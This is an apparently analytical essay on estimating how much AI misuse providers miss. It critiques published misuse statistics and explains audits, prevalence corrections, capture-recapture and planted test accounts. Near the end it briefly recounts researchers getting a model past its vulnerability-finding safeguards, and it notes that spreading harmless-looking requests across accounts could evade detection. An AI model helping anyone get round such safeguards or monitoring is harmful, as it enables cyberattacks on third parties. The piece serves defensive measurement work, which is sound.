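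To be among the 832, an account had to attract Anthropic's attention, get banned, and leave a record detailed enough to map onto the catalogue. Guru and colleagues disclose this last condition, but it could easily change the percentages. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts for writing malware and another 1,000 for writing phishing messages. Malware projects produce a lot of code and error messages, so 60% of those accounts have enough detail for the study, compared with 30% of the phishing accounts. The study then includes 600 malware accounts and 300 phishing accounts, so malware makes up 67% of the study but only half of the bans.

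The banned accounts may also be unrepresentative, since a classifier may recognise malicious code more easily than a polite fake email. The 67.3% therefore describes well-documented accounts that Anthropic caught, and the share of all AI-using hackers who write malware could be much higher or lower.

The same problem affects the finding that 80% of the actors used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent that runs commands and edits files probably leaves a fuller record than a chat does, so a sample chosen for detailed records will tend to over-represent its users. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network. Hackers may seldom want help with this, or they may do it by hand or with another company's model.

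Guru and colleagues also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of actors rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers conclude that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing and that these actors' activity carries more risk. A rising share can't show that the number of actors is growing. It is better evidence that their activity carries more risk, though the researchers acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise.

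Improved detection could raise the measured risk in two ways. New detectors may find dangerous accounts that the old ones missed. The risk score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a better classifier might raise an account's score even if the account's behavior hadn't changed. Anthropic could test the second possibility by rescoring accounts from the first half of the year with the later classifiers.

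The techniques shifted in the direction that Guru and colleagues describe. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell 8.6%. These changes give their conclusion some support, but they are modest, and Anthropic's detectors helped to select the sample.

Counting techniques doesn't measure danger well either. The median actor used 16 techniques. The actor with the highest possible score, whose espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, used 30, but dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many. The top-scoring actor stood out because its software let Claude Code carry out many stages of an attack with little human help, a capability the catalogue doesn't list.

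### No reported misuse on the strongest models

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic states that none of the misuse cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, its strongest, except for one distillation case. But Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical of misuse, so the report can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse for any model or to show that the safeguards on the strongest ones work. Those safeguards probably do deter some people, since Zhipu gave up on Fable and moved to other models.

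Fable also had little time to appear in that selection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released the model on June 9 and suspended it on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls. Access returned on July 1. The report covers December to August, so the public could use Fable for about 65 of the 274 days. From July 8, subscribers had to use separate credits for it, which probably reduced its use further. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations.

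A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a provider publishes 30 cases over the nine months, and a new model accounts for 5% of usage on the 65 days it is available. If the new model's safeguards make no difference and people misuse it at the same rate as the other models, the expected number of cases is 30 × 0.05 × 65/274, or about 0.36. The chance of seeing none is then about 70%.

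The safeguards can also change which model appears in the records. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system sends it to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 when access returned. If someone asks Fable for malware but gets help from Opus, the case might count as Opus misuse. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

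Anthropic's claim is stronger because the company required 30 days' data retention for these models, so its investigators could examine content that zero data retention might have hidden on older ones. An absence of cases is stronger evidence if the investigators had a better chance of finding them. To compare the models fairly, Anthropic would need to publish the number of cases per million sessions on each one and count blocked attempts separately. Even then, a low rate on Fable could mean that the misuse had moved elsewhere.

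### Scam checks and scams

In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an earlier OpenAI newsletter, said that for every attempt by a scammer, three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves. A recap of an OpenAI event compares scam-detection interactions with scammers' attempts. Only the October report includes the words "up to".

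The ratio depends on whether one counts people, messages or attempts, because one person may send ten messages about a suspicious email and one scammer may make a hundred attempts in an afternoon. The October report doesn't explain how OpenAI counted either kind of use.

The newsletter says that scam checks account for around 15 million messages a month. If the ratio also refers to messages and is exactly three to one, scammers send about 5 million. But scam checks are much easier to recognise than scammers' requests. The newsletter advises people to paste in a message and ask, "Does this look like a scam?", while scammers mostly asked for simple things like translation. One centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. OpenAI acknowledges that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates could be innocent or abusive, depending on the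 context.

If OpenAI recognised all the scam checks but only a quarter of the scammers' messages, scammers would be sending 20 million messages a month instead of 5 million. People would then be using ChatGPT to run scams more often than to spot them. OpenAI probably misses some scam checks too, such as a question about whether a letter is really from the user's bank. Without estimates of how many messages of each kind OpenAI misses, nobody can tell which use is more common.

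The ratio is also a poor measure of whether ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes. One Cambodian operation used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, so a single answer could reach thousands of people. A scam check usually helps one person, and only if the answer is right. OpenAI saw ChatGPT correctly identify scams from every operation in its report, which shows that the model can do this but not how often it succeeds.

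### Auditing accounts at random

Bans, case studies and ratios all leave out misuse that nobody noticed, though a provider can try to estimate how much there is. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

Random reviews, which can reveal a detector's blind spots, can also put an upper limit on the total amount of misuse. Suppose the provider has 10 million accounts, fully reviews 30,000 of them and finds no misuse. If p is the share of accounts that misuse the model, the chance of finding none in n accounts is

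(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest misuse rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding no misuse in a sample of n accounts is about 3/n. For 30,000 accounts, that is 1 in 10,000. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1,000 of its 10 million accounts misuse the model.

The limit of 1,000 accounts assumes that reviewers recognise misuse whenever they read it. If they miss half of it, as they easily could in dual-use biology, the limit doubles to 2,000.

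At 20 minutes per account, the audit would take 10,000 hours. If the service had 100 serious misusers, the provider would still find none of them about 74% of the time. The audit would be far more useful for measuring common misuse. If 1% of accounts sent spam, the sample would contain about 300 of them, and the provider could estimate the true share at between about 0.9% and 1.1%.

### Correcting the flag rate

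A provider already knows what share of accounts its detector flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, converts this into an estimate of misuse. With π, s and f standing for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate, as in Bayes' rule, the share of accounts flagged is

q = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

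Suppose the detector flags 0.12% of accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.10% and a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate is 0.0002/0.799, or about 0.025%, which is 2,500 accounts out of 10 million. Small errors in the false-positive rate make a huge difference:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated misusers among 10 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 80% | about 5,000 |
| 0.10% | 80% | about 2,500 |
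| 0.12% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.10% | 40% | about 5,000 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.13%, the formula would give a negative number of misusers. To measure the rate, the provider could run the detector on 100,000 accounts that it knows to be innocent, if it could find that many. It would expect about 100 false alarms, but chance could easily produce 80 or 120. Even this large test would therefore leave the estimated number of misusers between zero and 5,000.

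The flag rate can't be used here as an estimate of the false-positive rate, although it is accurate enough for predicting false alarms. It would make q equal to f, and the formula would return zero however much misuse there was.

A better approach is to investigate a random sample of the flagged accounts. If one in six of those sampled turns out to be misuse, then about 2,000 of the 12,000 accounts flagged in the example belong to misusers. Dividing by the detector's sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 2,500 misusers in total. The provider no longer needs to know the false-positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, but it still needs to know the sensitivity, and it needs investigators who can judge the flagged cases correctly.

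### Comparing two lists of actors

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many marked fish are in the next catch. A provider can estimate the number of actors misusing its models in a similar way if it has two separate ways of finding them.

Suppose its own detectors find 40 actors, outside tips reveal 20, and eight are on both lists. The detectors have found eight of the 20 actors in the tips, or 40%. If they find the same share of all actors, the total is 40/0.4, or 100. The general formula is

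total ≈ (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

The two lists together contain 52 different actors, so the estimate implies that the provider has missed 48.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an actor more likely to be on the other. Careless actors probably break this assumption, because they reveal themselves to the provider and leave traces that outsiders can find. Suppose there are 100 careless actors and 200 others so careful that neither source ever finds them. The lists would be the same as if the careful actors didn't exist, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number is 300.

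The estimate can also be too high. If the detectors mostly find biological misuse while tips mostly concern propaganda, few actors will be on both lists, even if each source finds nearly everyone in its own area. Investigators may also fail to recognise the same actor on both lists. If they miss two of the eight matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. With so few matches, chance also affects the result, since five matches would give an estimate of 160 and eleven would give 73.

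The provider also has to record what it would have detected without the tips. Anthropic would need to know whether its own detectors had found, or would have found, the influence operations it received tips about before it could use those tips in this calculation. That is hard to determine once investigators have acted on a tip. Running the detectors on stored records from before the tip arrived would give a clearer answer.

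### Planting test cases

Random audits and the Rogan–Gladen correction both depend on how much misuse the detectors or reviewers miss. A provider can measure this by having testers open accounts and imitate a known kind of misuse, without telling the reviewers which accounts are theirs. The provider then counts how many of these accounts it catches and how long that takes.

If a detector catches 40 of 50 planted accounts, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. In the Rogan–Gladen example, this range would put the number of misusers between about 2,200 and 3,000 if the false-positive rate were known exactly. The uncertainty from the false-positive rate is much larger.

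Planted cases can test the whole process, including human review. A classifier may flag an account correctly, but a reviewer may then dismiss the alert or never get to it. If the provider also plants some misusing accounts in a random audit, it can see whether the reviewers really do miss half of them. It can add harmless accounts that look suspicious to check whether reviewers are calling everything misuse. The provider has to keep all the planted accounts out of the training data, or the next detector will learn to recognise the testers.

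Missing a test case is strong evidence of a gap, but catching one is weaker evidence that detection works, because testers can imitate only the misuse they know about and may do so too obviously. For example, a tester who opens one new account and asks for malware on the first day does not closely resemble an actor with a year of ordinary use and a pool of relay accounts. The 80% therefore applies only to misuse like the test cases.

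Outside researchers have tested Anthropic's blocking classifiers in a similar way. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. These tests are useful, but they only measure whether the system blocks a request. An actor who spreads harmless-looking requests over several accounts could still escape notice. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags benign coding requests more often, so the number of flags could have risen after July 1 without any increase in misuse.

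### What companies have to report

Anthropic's regular enforcement figures don't include any of these estimates. Its transparency page reports the number of bans, appeals and overturned bans, but not the reasons for the bans or an estimate of the misuse Anthropic missed. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to spammers, resellers, or people in unsupported countries.

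The page gives more detail about child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matches files to known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. A similar breakdown of bans would help outsiders see whether an increase came from a new detector. But even the reporting figures are hard to compare over time, because the figure for the previous half-year, 5,005, counted pieces of content instead of reports.

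European and Californian rules concentrate on serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

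The European Commission also considers it essential that companies prepare for incidents by continuously tracking and documenting relevant information. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early warning signs are often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns of an incident. The Commission also says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. Good records would help a company carry out a random audit or test a new detector on old cases, but keeping them doesn't oblige it to do either.

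California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must also publish a report covering its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and their assessments of catastrophic risk. This report describes what the model might do, because there is no public usage to measure yet.

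The California Legislature's text of the law requires an incident report to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to report how many similar cases it looked for or how likely its detectors were to find them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that state officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that the reports are exempt from California's public records law. A researcher therefore could not use the public records law to obtain the reports and compare them with a company's published bans.
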